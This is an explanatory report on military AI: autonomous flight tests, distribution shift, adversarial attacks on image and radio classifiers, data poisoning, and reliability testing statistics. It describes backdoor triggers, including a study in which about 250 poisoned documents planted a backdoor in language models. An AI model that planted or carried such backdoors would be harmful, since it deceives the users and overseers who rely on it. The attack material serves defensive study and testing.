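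Engineers can model airflow around an F-16 fairly well in normal flight, but mud, loose gravel and hidden ditches are hard to simulate, so teams working on ground vehicles depend heavily on recorded drives. However, a ground vehicle can usually stop if its learned policy fails. At 10 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared, it stops in 12.5 metres (v²/2a). An aircraft has no equivalent option, so whatever takes over from a failing policy has to keep it flying.

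### Live sensors and longer ranges

The contest agents received perfect information about their opponents. In April 2026, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed tested an agent that used sensor data instead, in a project called Have Heat. An infrared sensor in a pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet, and the agent steered towards it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not how many the team attempted. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in ten. A single cooperative target is also much easier to track than several that are trying to hide. A parallel project tested rules to keep an agent within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, and the aircraft is due to receive a radar.

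DARPA's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is meant for combat beyond visual range, with several aircraft on each side. The quality of the observations matters at least as much as the flying in such combat. At 50 kilometres, a 0.5° error in direction misplaces a target by more than 400 metres. Contacts may disappear for a while or turn out to be decoys. The result of a decision to fire may not be known for a minute or more, which makes it harder to learn which action led to the reward.

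The programme will use ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control and leaves the jet's core software unchanged. DARPA (2026) announced in July that the first modified F-16 was flying under an agent's control at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a pilot on board to monitor it. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform in combat and whether people could trust them. The announcement describes a working test aircraft but gives no results for combat beyond visual range.

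### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is also developing uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) describes the YFQ-44A's flight as semi-autonomous. The term refers here to how the aircraft flies, whereas in US weapons policy it refers to who selects the targets.

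Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that an operator at a ground console sent mission-level commands for more than four hours on a later YFQ-42A flight. Software from Collins Aerospace interpreted the commands and exchanged data with the aircraft's own flight control system. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot in flight gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions, which the YFQ-44A's onboard software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), an exercise that July focused on refuelling, loading inert missiles and relaunching the jets. Commanders can therefore learn more from that exercise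 about logistics than about combat skill.

None of these accounts says that a learned policy flies either aircraft. Engineers could hand-code all the software needed to follow an order such as "patrol this area", and autopilots have flown planned routes for decades. The X-62A results therefore can't serve as evidence for the uncrewed jets unless the Air Force or the manufacturers disclose which functions the X-62A shares with them.

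| Aircraft | Learned functions | Functions outside the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed's simulated F-16, 2020 | Stick, rudder and throttle inputs; choice of tactics | Flight control system |
| X-62A dogfights, 2022–2024 | Flight path during combat manoeuvres | Safety trip system; crew's disengage switch |
| X-62A missile evasion, 2025 | Evasive manoeuvres | Simulated missile data; take-off by the crew |
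| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | Steering towards the target | Infrared tracking system that supplies the target data |
| Modified F-16s, 2026 | Flight control by the agent under test | The jet's core software; pilot's switch |
| YFQ-42A | Not disclosed | Mission commands from an operator; other functions not specified as learned or conventional |
| YFQ-44A | Not disclosed | Tactical orders from a pilot; other functions not specified as learned or conventional |

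## Failures under changed conditions and deliberate deception

A trained model can give wrong answers in the field even when every part of the system works as intended. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. A recogniser trained on tanks in sand may miss the same tanks in snow. A radio classifier trained on recordings from one receiver may perform poorly with another whose filters and clock differ slightly.

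An enemy can also cause errors during use by altering a signal, object or image to deceive the model. Engineers call the result an adversarial input. A crew might paint a missile launcher with a pattern that makes a recogniser label it a bus. A transmitter might add a faint signal that makes a classifier mistake one modulation for another.

Data poisoning corrupts the examples used in training. Someone with access to the image files could take every launcher that carries a certain symbol and relabel it as a truck. An enemy may be able to poison radio data without access to any files, because analysts learn about foreign radars by recording them, and the enemy decides what its radars transmit in peacetime.

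Changed conditions and deliberate deception may both lead a model to give a wrong label with high confidence, but the remedies differ. The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the model on new recordings from the field, which can make it worse if the enemy is manipulating those recordings.

### When the pictures change

A model's test accuracy is an average over the conditions in the test. Suppose a recogniser is right 95% of the time on bare ground and 30% of the time in snow. If 5% of the test images show snow, it scores about 92%. In a winter when 60% of the images show snow, the same model scores 56%. Testers who knew the model's accuracy in each condition could have predicted that drop, but they can't predict performance in conditions missing from the test. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies chapter on the US Department of the Air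 Force (DAF), says that fielded models are certain to meet such conditions.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for detecting missiles. It did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. With data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program's confidence was 90%.

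The 90% figure measures the program's confidence, so it doesn't show what any user believed. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and the account doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't give the number of images. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% in "real conditions", but the original account describes a test. The episode is still a clear case of bad calibration. A rule that accepted only high-confidence detections would probably have let most of the errors through.

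Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces may have many overhead images of a foreign missile but almost none from other angles, and they can't photograph more, so developers generate artificial images. Like the simulated signals used to train Joly and colleagues' radio classifier, these may be a useful start, but real examples are still needed.

The best-known figures for Project Maven are also several years old. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the training images came disproportionately from deserts. Neither account says how accurate the analysts were in those conditions. Some of the drop in accuracy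 may come from images that show too little for anyone to identify the objects in them, which retraining can't fix.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models had not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with the author of a book on the project. US staff gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight, partly on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing locations to Ukraine with Maven's help, and that it passed 267 on its busiest day. That count indicates how much the Corps used the system but doesn't measure the models' accuracy.

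*Point, click, destroy*, a review of the same book, gives a cleaner example of distribution shift. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Bad weather doesn't explain the drop. However, the figures are second-hand, and the review doesn't define "success". They also describe early models, so they don't show how accurate Maven is in 2026.

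To repair models that fail when conditions change, the National Academies committee wants aircraft to record sensor data in a form that developers can use for training. It also wants each retrained model to pass tests under both the old and new conditions. Commercial tools for this work are often designed for a constant, fast connection, which forward units rarely have. Software can also flag unfamiliar inputs during a mission, but someone still has to label them correctly.

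### When the radio path changes

Radio fingerprinting is especially fragile because the receiver never observes the transmitter alone. At each frequency f, the signal it records is roughly

y(f) = s(f) t(f) h(f) r(f)

where s is the signal the sender meant to transmit, t the distortion from the transmitter's hardware, h the effect of the path through the air, and r the distortion from the receiver. A fingerprinting network should learn t. If every training recording of a device comes from one place and one receiver, the network can score just as well by learning the product of t, h and r. Moving a desk changes h, and replacing the receiver changes r.

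*Exposing the Fingerprint* (2020) measured the loss. A change in the channel cut accuracy from 85% to 9% in the study's own recordings, and from 30% to 17% in a larger dataset from DARPA. Equalisation, which estimates the distortion from a known part of each packet and divides it out, recovered up to 23 percentage points. It can't recover everything, because the receiver estimates t, h and r together, so dividing out their product also removes part of the fingerprint.

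Classifying modulations is easier than telling apart two radios of the same model, because modulations differ much more. Even so, Joly and colleagues' network lost more than half its accuracy when its input changed from simulated signals to real recordings.

Cao, Adhikari and colleagues found in 2025 that when conditions changed, their fingerprinting networks often mistook a given device for one particular other device. An attacker who discovers this pattern can choose a radio that the network will mistake for a trusted one, without altering the radio's signal. A confidence threshold did not reliably prevent such attacks on networks trained on raw signals.

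### The worst change within a limit

Random noise raises a model's score in some places and lowers it in others, so most of its effect cancels. For an input x with the correct label y, an adversary instead looks for the most harmful change δ, the one that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible while keeping every element of δ within ±ε. In an image, ε might be 8 brightness levels out of 255, which a person would barely notice.

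A simple model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with weights all of size w. Changing each pixel by ε in a random direction typically moves the score by εw√10,000, or 100εw. If every change is instead made in the harmful direction, the score moves by 10,000εw, a hundred times as far. Trained networks are more complicated, but for small input changes many behave enough like a weighted sum for the same thing to happen.

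Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using small colour pictures of ten kinds of object and the limit of 8 levels. Attacks cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.2% to 3.5%. A network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, kept 45.8% accuracy under attack but reached only 87.3% on unaltered pictures. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had raised accuracy under attack to about 74% on the same kind of test, with far more computation and artificial training images.

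The National Academies identified the same trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, and warned that defences built for known attacks don't work against new ones. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven of them worked by making the slope of the loss hard to calculate, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

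Certified defences avoid this contest by proving that no change below a given size can alter the answer. In one method, the software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the original can't overturn it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified correct answers for 49% of photographs in a large standard test. Their limit on the size of the change was 0.5, calculated as the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds that limit, so the guarantee would not cover a sticker on a truck.

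### From data files to real objects and radio waves

Many attacks edit a file after the camera or receiver has recorded it. But an enemy usually has to alter the object itself or transmit a signal, and distance, angle, light and interference then affect the result.

Some attacks work even when the camera is moving. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their target network classified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had full access to the network and picked out the sign in each image, so the network did not have to find it. A drone that searches a whole landscape from changing heights would be harder to fool.

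Radio attackers are instead limited by power. A window of 128 I/Q pairs contains 256 numbers. Against a model that takes a weighted sum of them, a perturbation perfectly aligned with the weights does as much harm as random noise with 256 times the power, or about 24 decibels more. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) found that, on simulated signals, adversarial perturbations reduced a modulation classifier's accuracy much more than ordinary jamming of equal power.

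A perturbation sent over the air is hard to align. If it arrives with a phase error φ, its effect on the simple model shrinks by a factor of cos φ. At 2.4 gigahertz the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so an error of about 3 centimetres in the distance shifts the phase by 90° and removes the effect. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) showed in simulation that attacks become ineffective if they ignore the signal's path to the receiver, while attacks that account for it still work. An attacker who knows only how such paths usually behave can design a perturbation that works on average, though it is somewhat weaker.

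Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) tested attacks with real transmissions in *Hacking the Waveform*. On recorded data, their attacks cut the accuracy of fingerprinting and modulation classifiers by up to a factor of three. On a radio test bed, their method fooled the target network up to 97% of the time without access to its parameters. These are best cases from a controlled setting, but they show that such attacks can also work on transmitted signals.

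When a transmitter adds a perturbation to disguise its signal, the perturbation also interferes with the friendly receiver. If the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, the receiver's signal-to-noise ratio can't exceed 10 dB unless the receiver knows the perturbation and subtracts it.

### What an enemy has to know

The National Academies concluded in 2023 that published attacks and defences assume unimpeded access to the model, and that such attacks were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary protections. This argument is strong when the model runs on a guarded server, because an enemy outside the network cannot read every parameter or try thousands of inputs, as the attacker can in most of these experiments.

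Keeping a network secret may not fully protect it. Two networks trained for the same task often make similar mistakes, so an attacker can build a substitute and design attacks on that. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did so in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They sent images of handwritten digits to a commercial service, trained their own network using only the labels it returned, and designed attacks on that network. The service misclassified 84% of the altered images. This result may not carry over to military drones, because digits are much simpler than aerial photographs and an enemy can't normally send queries to a drone's network.

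An enemy can recover a drone from a field. Ukrainian analysts have already examined the components of Russia's V2U drones. If engineers can extract the model from a captured drone, they have the full access that the National Academies thought unlikely, and if the model is frozen, their copy will match it until the next update. Encryption may prevent extraction, but if the locked computer still runs, its captors can show it images and observe the output. The assumption that an enemy will lack full access is therefore much safer for Maven's servers than for expendable drones.

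Simple deception requires no access to the model. Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that eight US Marines tried to approach a DARPA-funded detector that engineers had trained on people walking. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. The detector caught none of the eight. The Marines needed only a rough idea of what the model had learned, although this is an anecdote about one prototype.

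Camouflage works on the same principle. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times for a 2026 article that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate rather than a trial result, though he has a commercial reason to claim a higher figure. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

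ARI, a US policy group, argues in an April 2026 paper that people should stay involved because they can recognise attacks that fool a model. A person would notice the man in the fir tree on a clear video, but would have little chance of spotting a radio perturbation weaker than the background noise.

### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA began Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 because existing defences each addressed a narrow set of attacks. The programme funded theory, broader defences and a shared way of testing them. In 2021 it released Armory, a virtual test bed in which researchers can run different defences against the same attacks. Using the same attacks matters because developers who choose their own tend to report flattering results.

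The programme also produced evidence about physical attacks in *APRICOT* (2020). Braunegg and colleagues printed patches designed to make detectors report objects that were not there, put them up in public places and took more than 1,000 photographs. They found it very hard to keep a patch effective as light, distance and angle varied. Some patches still produced the intended false object, occasionally even in a detector that had not been used to design them. Such attacks can therefore work outside the laboratory, but much less reliably than the best laboratory results suggest.

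GARD's experiments mostly concerned models and datasets, not complete weapons. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA announced in 2025, is meant to fill that gap. Its planned red team, a group that plays the enemy, would attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles with physical, electronic and cyber methods as well as adversarial inputs. DARPA's programme description gives no findings, so it doesn't show how well any fielded vehicle resists attack.

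Such exercises could show how an attack on one model affects the whole system, which tests on isolated models do not. An altered image might fool a recogniser for half a second before the tracker corrects the error, or it might send the drone towards the wrong vehicle. The National Academies recommended a standing red-team effort for the Air Force, and noted that nobody yet understood well how attacks affect people and models working together.

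### Corrupted training data

Crude poisoning lowers accuracy on all kinds of input, and developers may notice. A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them a false label. The model learns to give that label when the trigger is present but behaves normally without it.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor in a road sign recogniser. The network performed well on ordinary signs but misread most stop signs that carried a small sticker. The backdoor survived when the researchers retrained the network for another country's signs, and the trigger then lowered accuracy by an average of 25%. A military developer who starts from a public model, as many do to save time, could inherit a weakness in the same way.

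Testing on held-back images won't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because even a black-and-white patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰. More efficient searches exist, but the National Academies warned that state-of-the-art tests may not detect some backdoors before they activate.

Large training sets offer less protection against data poisoning than one might expect. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when triggered, and the result may not carry over to image or radio models.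 But it undermines the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data.

Attackers can also exploit field updates. Under Scaleout's federated scheme, ground stations send changes to a central program that merges them. If the program takes a plain average over 20 stations, an attacker who controls one station can shift the result by any amount by sending a change 20 times that size. Capping each change or taking the median limits the damage, but it may also discard the unusual change sent by a station that is the first to encounter a new kind of camouflage. A record of where each training example came from helps a reviewer distinguish such a change from an attack.

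### Errors common to a whole fleet

Engineers have long protected aircraft from hardware faults by installing spares. Suppose each of three computers gives a wrong output with probability p = 0.01, and the aircraft follows the majority. If faults are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

or about once in 3,400 cases. Now suppose the computers work perfectly but run the same frozen model on the same image, and the model errs on 1% of images. All three make the same mistake, so the majority is still wrong once in 100 cases. The spares protect against a broken chip but not against an unfamiliar camouflage net.

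Partial overlap in errors is nearly as bad as complete overlap. If half of each computer's errors are common to all three and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong in about one case in 200, so using three computers instead of one only halves the error rate.

The same arithmetic applies across a fleet. If 100 drones each have an independent 2% chance of failing, a commander can expect about two failures per raid, and ten or more would occur on fewer than one raid in 10,000. If they share a model that fails in conditions found on 2% of raids, the average is still two failures per raid, but all 100 drones fail on one raid in fifty and none fail on the others. A commander can make up for a few losses by sending extra drones, but this doesn't help when they all fail together. An enemy who has found an adversarial pattern can also choose when to cause such a failure.

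Using different models helps if they make different mistakes, which is never certain. Transfer attacks work because separately trained networks share weaknesses, and networks trained on the same images share the gaps in that data. Separately written programs have a similar problem. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently from the same specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

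Adding a different kind of sensor usually gives more protection than adding another network. A painted pattern that fools a camera has little effect on radar, although a good decoy may fool both. Pairing a trained model with a written rule can help for the same reason. For example, the rule can reject a "tank" that is two metres long. These combinations still need tests in which both parts face the same difficult conditions, because multiplying their separate error rates assumes that their errors are independent, which the test is supposed to establish.

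## What testing can and cannot show

Testers can try a weapon or radio only so many times, in only some of the conditions it will meet, and then have to infer how it will perform in the rest. Engineers have long had statistical rules for what they can infer from limited tests. The same rules apply to learning systems, but the assumptions behind the rules are much harder to meet.

### Counting trials without a failure

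Suppose a drone has a reliability R, the probability that it completes a mission. If missions are independent, the probability that it completes n of them in a row is Rⁿ. A drone with a lower reliability would be even less likely to do so. Testers therefore choose a confidence level C and make n large enough that Rⁿ is no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

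n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the drone has to complete 299 missions without a failure. This number is ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = −2.996/−0.01005 ≈ 298.1, rounded up.

| Reliability to show | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 23,025 | 29,956 |

The number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the buyer's maximum failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. A maximum one-tenth as high requires ten times as many trials.

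A 95% confidence level means that a drone with a reliability below 99% has less than a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. It does not mean that a drone that passed has a 95% chance of being at least 99% reliable, because that probability also depends on how reliable such drones usually are.

Even a drone with a reliability of 99.9% has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 missions, and therefore of failing the test. Testers can choose to accept one failure, but they then need 473 missions, and they have to set this rule before they start. If they extend the test only after seeing a failure, the stated confidence no longer holds.

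### Where learning systems strain the formula

The formula assumes independent trials. A recogniser running at 30 images a second processes 299 images in about ten seconds, but they all show nearly the same scene. Suppose testers use 300 images, 15 from each of 20 flights, and results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.5, which is 8, leaving the equivalent of about 38 independent trials. Even if all 38 succeed, they show a reliability of only about 92%.

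It also assumes that the trials resemble a random sample of real missions. Nobody can sample future missions, and an enemy doesn't choose conditions at random. A recogniser could pass 299 trials even though it fails every time on one particular camouflage pattern. Adversarial testing, in which a team searches for such patterns, can prove that a weakness exists. If the team finds nothing, an enemy with more time or better information may still find one.

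Finally, the system has to stay the same. The X-62A team kept changing the software and the agents over 21 test flights, so the flights can't be counted as repeated trials of any single version. If they had been independent trials of one system, and none had needed a pilot to take over, they would show at 95% confidence that at least 87% of flights need no takeover. A system that adapts in the field causes the same problem even within a single test, because it can change during the test.

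### From a model to a unit in the field

Developers can afford thousands of trials mainly in the early stages of testing. In a model test, they run a recogniser on images held back from training, which costs little once people have labelled the images. A system test then connects the model to its camera, computer, tracker and controls, and new faults can appear. For example, the recogniser may slow down when it shares a processor with the tracker, or video compression may remove details that the test images preserved.

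The next stage is simulation with real equipment, which engineers call hardware-in-the-loop testing. They put the drone's flight computer on a bench and feed it simulated camera images and position data. The computer's commands move a simulated drone, and the drone's new position determines the next image. The computer runs with its real delays, but a simulated crash damages nothing, so testers can cut the radio link at the worst moment a thousand times. A cheaper method, software-in-the-loop testing, runs the same program on an ordinary computer but can miss faults that depend on the hardware.

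Simulated missions are evidence only about conditions that the simulator includes. Suppose a drone completes 29,956 of them without a failure, enough to show 99.99% reliability. If the simulator leaves out ice, and ice on the lens makes the drone fail on 1% of real missions, its true reliability is at most 99%. Testers therefore validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with physical tests. Programmes don't always budget for this work. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) rejected one test plan and one master plan for lack of this funding, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

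In an operational test, typical users carry out realistic missions with the complete system. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, government testers traditionally do this before full-rate production begins. Operational testing is the first stage at which the crew's training, the maintenance and the opponent's responses can all affect the result. It is expensive, and 29 missions without a failure show only 90% reliability.

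The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, recommends examining trust and human–machine teamwork during design, because problems found later can require costly rework.

Trials at the last stage are therefore much more realistic than those at the early stages, but there are far fewer of them. Combining results from different stages requires evidence that results at one stage predict those at the next. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance. For example, if most missions fail because the link drops too early, raising a recogniser's recall from 90% to 95% will hardly change how many succeed.

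Testers can also mix the stages. The Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems recommends live, virtual and constructive testing, which combines real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. For instance, one real drone could fly with 20 simulated ones to test its coordination software without the cost or danger of launching all 21.

### Covering the operating envelope

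An average over many conditions can hide a serious failure in one of them, so testers try to cover the whole operating envelope. Suppose a drone must work in six kinds of weather, over five kinds of terrain, against five types of target, at five levels of jamming, at four times of day and at four altitudes. That makes 12,000 combinations. Showing 99% reliability in each would take nearly 3.6 million test missions.

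Testers can choose a smaller set in several ways. They can group conditions that should produce the same behaviour and test one example from each group. They can concentrate on boundaries, such as the lowest light in which the camera is supposed to work. Or they can use pairwise coverage, choosing missions so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. In this example, that takes at least 30 missions, because each mission covers only one of the 30 pairs of weather and terrain, and a few dozen should be enough. These missions will reveal a failure that always occurs when snow and jamming coincide, but they may miss one that also requires a low sun.

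Design of experiments, which DOT&E promotes, gets more information from each trial. Suppose testers fly 40 missions, ten in each combination of day or night and jamming or no jamming. They can compare the 20 day missions with the 20 night missions, and use the same 40 to compare jamming with no jamming. This method works well when performance changes gradually or in a pattern the testers anticipated.

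Trained models don't always behave consistently on similar inputs. A recogniser that works with the sun at 5° and at 25° above the horizon may fail at 15°, where shadows resemble the outline of another vehicle. The adversarial examples in earlier experiments show that a very small change to an input can sometimes change the label. A model may therefore treat two images differently even if they look equivalent to a tester, so a successful test on one is weaker evidence about the other than it would be for a conventional program.

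A sensible response to a gap in test coverage is to restrict the conditions in which the system is approved for use. If nobody has tested a recogniser in snow, its approval can exclude snow until someone does. The Department of Defense guidebook applies this idea through task-based certification, which approves a system for particular tasks instead of in general. Such restrictions protect people only if commanders know about them and obey them. Gaps in coverage are common. DOT&E often attached conditions to the test plans it approved in fiscal year 2025, and one frequent reason was that the plans did not adequately cover environments, including arctic and tropical ones.

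### How much evidence survives an update

When developers retrain a drone's recogniser, earlier tests of the drone's motor and battery remain valid as long as the new model doesn't change how the drone uses them. But earlier tests of the recogniser were run on a different model, so their results may not apply to the new one. The usual remedy is to repeat the old tests on the new version (regression testing), alongside the tests under new conditions that the National Academies recommended.

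Total scores can hide a regression. Suppose the old version of a drone's image classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one 960. The new version may have fixed 40 errors and introduced 30. The gain of 10 is then only slightly larger than its standard error, √(40 + 30) or about 8, so chance could easily explain it. If most of the 30 new errors are ambulances labeled as command vehicles, the update has made the drone more dangerous despite its higher score.

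Testers sometimes give old trials partial credit. If the previous version completed 299 missions without a failure, and engineers judge that each is worth half a trial of the new version, 150 successes with the new version would restore the claim of 99% reliability. But that judgement could be wrong. If the update changed the model so much that the old trials are worth nothing, the 150 new ones support a claim of only 98%.

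Frequent updates also give a weak system repeated chances to pass. Suppose ten successive versions each have a reliability just below 99%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing test images creates a similar problem, because developers gradually learn which changes raise the score on those images. Collecting new test data for every version would help, but it is hard to do quickly enough to meet the Pentagon's target of deploying new commercial AI models within 30 days of release.

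### Testing an adaptive radio by its behaviour

A radio that changes its own settings is difficult to test one part at a time, because a good spectrum sensor is of little use if the radio responds badly to what the sensor detects. *A Test Methodology for Evaluating Cognitive Radio Systems* (Thompson, 2014), from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, proposes judging the whole radio by its behaviour. The tester measures how well the radio's own link works and how much the radio harms the primary user, the radio with priority on the band. To measure harm, the tester counts the data the primary user still delivers instead of estimating the interference it receives.

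Thompson tried the method with two pairs of radios on a laboratory bench. One pair acted as the primary user and transmitted in five patterns, from a single narrow signal to a scattered one that filled three-quarters of the band. The second pair shared the band using one of four waveforms, with its adaptive software either on or off. Each run lasted 60 seconds, and Thompson repeated each combination about 25 to 30 times in random order.

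With the software on, the adaptive pair delivered more data in 11 of the 20 combinations, and the primary user delivered more in 19 and no less in the other. The difference was greatest when the primary user filled most of the band. The adaptive pair's widest waveform then carried about 6.1 million bits a second with the software off and only 0.16 million with it on, because the software kept it away from occupied frequencies. A test of the radio's own link alone would have ranked it far lower with the software on, even though it interfered with the primary user when the software was off.

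A buyer still has to decide how much weight to give each user. Thompson scored the radios once with equal weights and once with 75% of the weight on the primary user. Such a change can reverse a ranking. Suppose the neighbour is the primary user, and radio A scores 1.0 for its own link and 0.6 for its neighbour's, while radio B scores 0.5 and 1.0. A wins 0.80 to 0.75 with equal weights, but B wins 0.88 to 0.70 with 75% of the weight on the neighbour.

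The software in these experiments followed written rules and did not learn. With software that learns, testers can use the same method by running each scenario for a fixed time and measuring performance at set points, such as after 1, 5 and 15 minutes. A learning radio might lose 20% of its packets in the first minute of jamming, 5% by the fifth and 2% by the fifteenth. Whether that is good enough depends on how long its users can wait for the losses to fall.

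When testers repeat a jamming scenario, a learning radio may lose only 2% of its packets from the start, because it has kept what it learned about the jammer. Against a different jammer, that learning may make it slower to respond than a new radio. Repeated runs therefore differ for reasons other than chance. Testers can restore the radio's original memory before every run, which makes the runs comparable but measures only how a new radio performs. Alternatively, they can put several radios through different histories and count each history as one trial. Ten radios then provide only ten trials, even if they send millions of packets. If all ten succeed, testers can be 95% confident only that reliability is at least 74%.

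Testers have to know that a radio learns before they can choose between these designs. CNAS recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new testing concerns, so that users and testers don't encounter "hidden AI".

A realistic test also needs realistic opponents. Thompson's attempt to repeat the experiments in a radio emulator, which would have allowed a wider range of signals, produced no useful results. For outdoor ranges, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the March 2026 annual report, calls for more transmitters to imitate enemy radars and jammers, and for mobile receivers to record which signals were present. It reports that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by intelligence agencies for their operational tests. A learning jammer that did well against those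 two might have learned to beat only them.

### What the official reviews found

DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it assessed in fiscal year 2025, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The causes of the shortfalls included early fielding without an operational test and tests of equipment that didn't represent what the forces received. The second cause is especially relevant to learning systems, because two drones that look identical may carry different models.

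DOT&E rated 4 of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess (36%) as fully effective in operational use, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With 11 systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 65%, so the lower rate isn't good evidence of a decline. The figures also cover every kind of weapon and large computer system, and don't separate out those with trained models.

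To address shortages of equipment and skills for testing learning systems, the DOT&E chapter on resources calls for ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely on assigned frequencies, and a credible synthetic range for hardware-in-the-loop testing of autonomous systems. It also calls for more staff who can analyse the data needed to quantify the risks of AI-enabled systems. These requests for investment show what testers think they lack, but do not measure how much worse their tests are as a result.

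In a December 2025 review, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies for weapons in general with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, gathering users' feedback throughout and using digital twins, which are computer models kept matched to particular real products. The policies for urgent purchases and software contained some of these practices, but those for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO did not assess the changes that the Secretary of Defense ordered in November 2025, which include less test oversight and faster fielding.

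CNAS concentrated on AI and autonomy and found problems that better schedules alone won't solve. Pentagon principles for responsible AI use terms such as "equitable" that testers can't measure until someone translates them into performance figures. Programmes build separate simulators when they could share validated ones. Test safety rules are written as if a crew were on board, although crashing an uncrewed aircraft on an empty range mostly costs money. Relaxing those rules could allow more trials, including some near the limits where failures are most likely.

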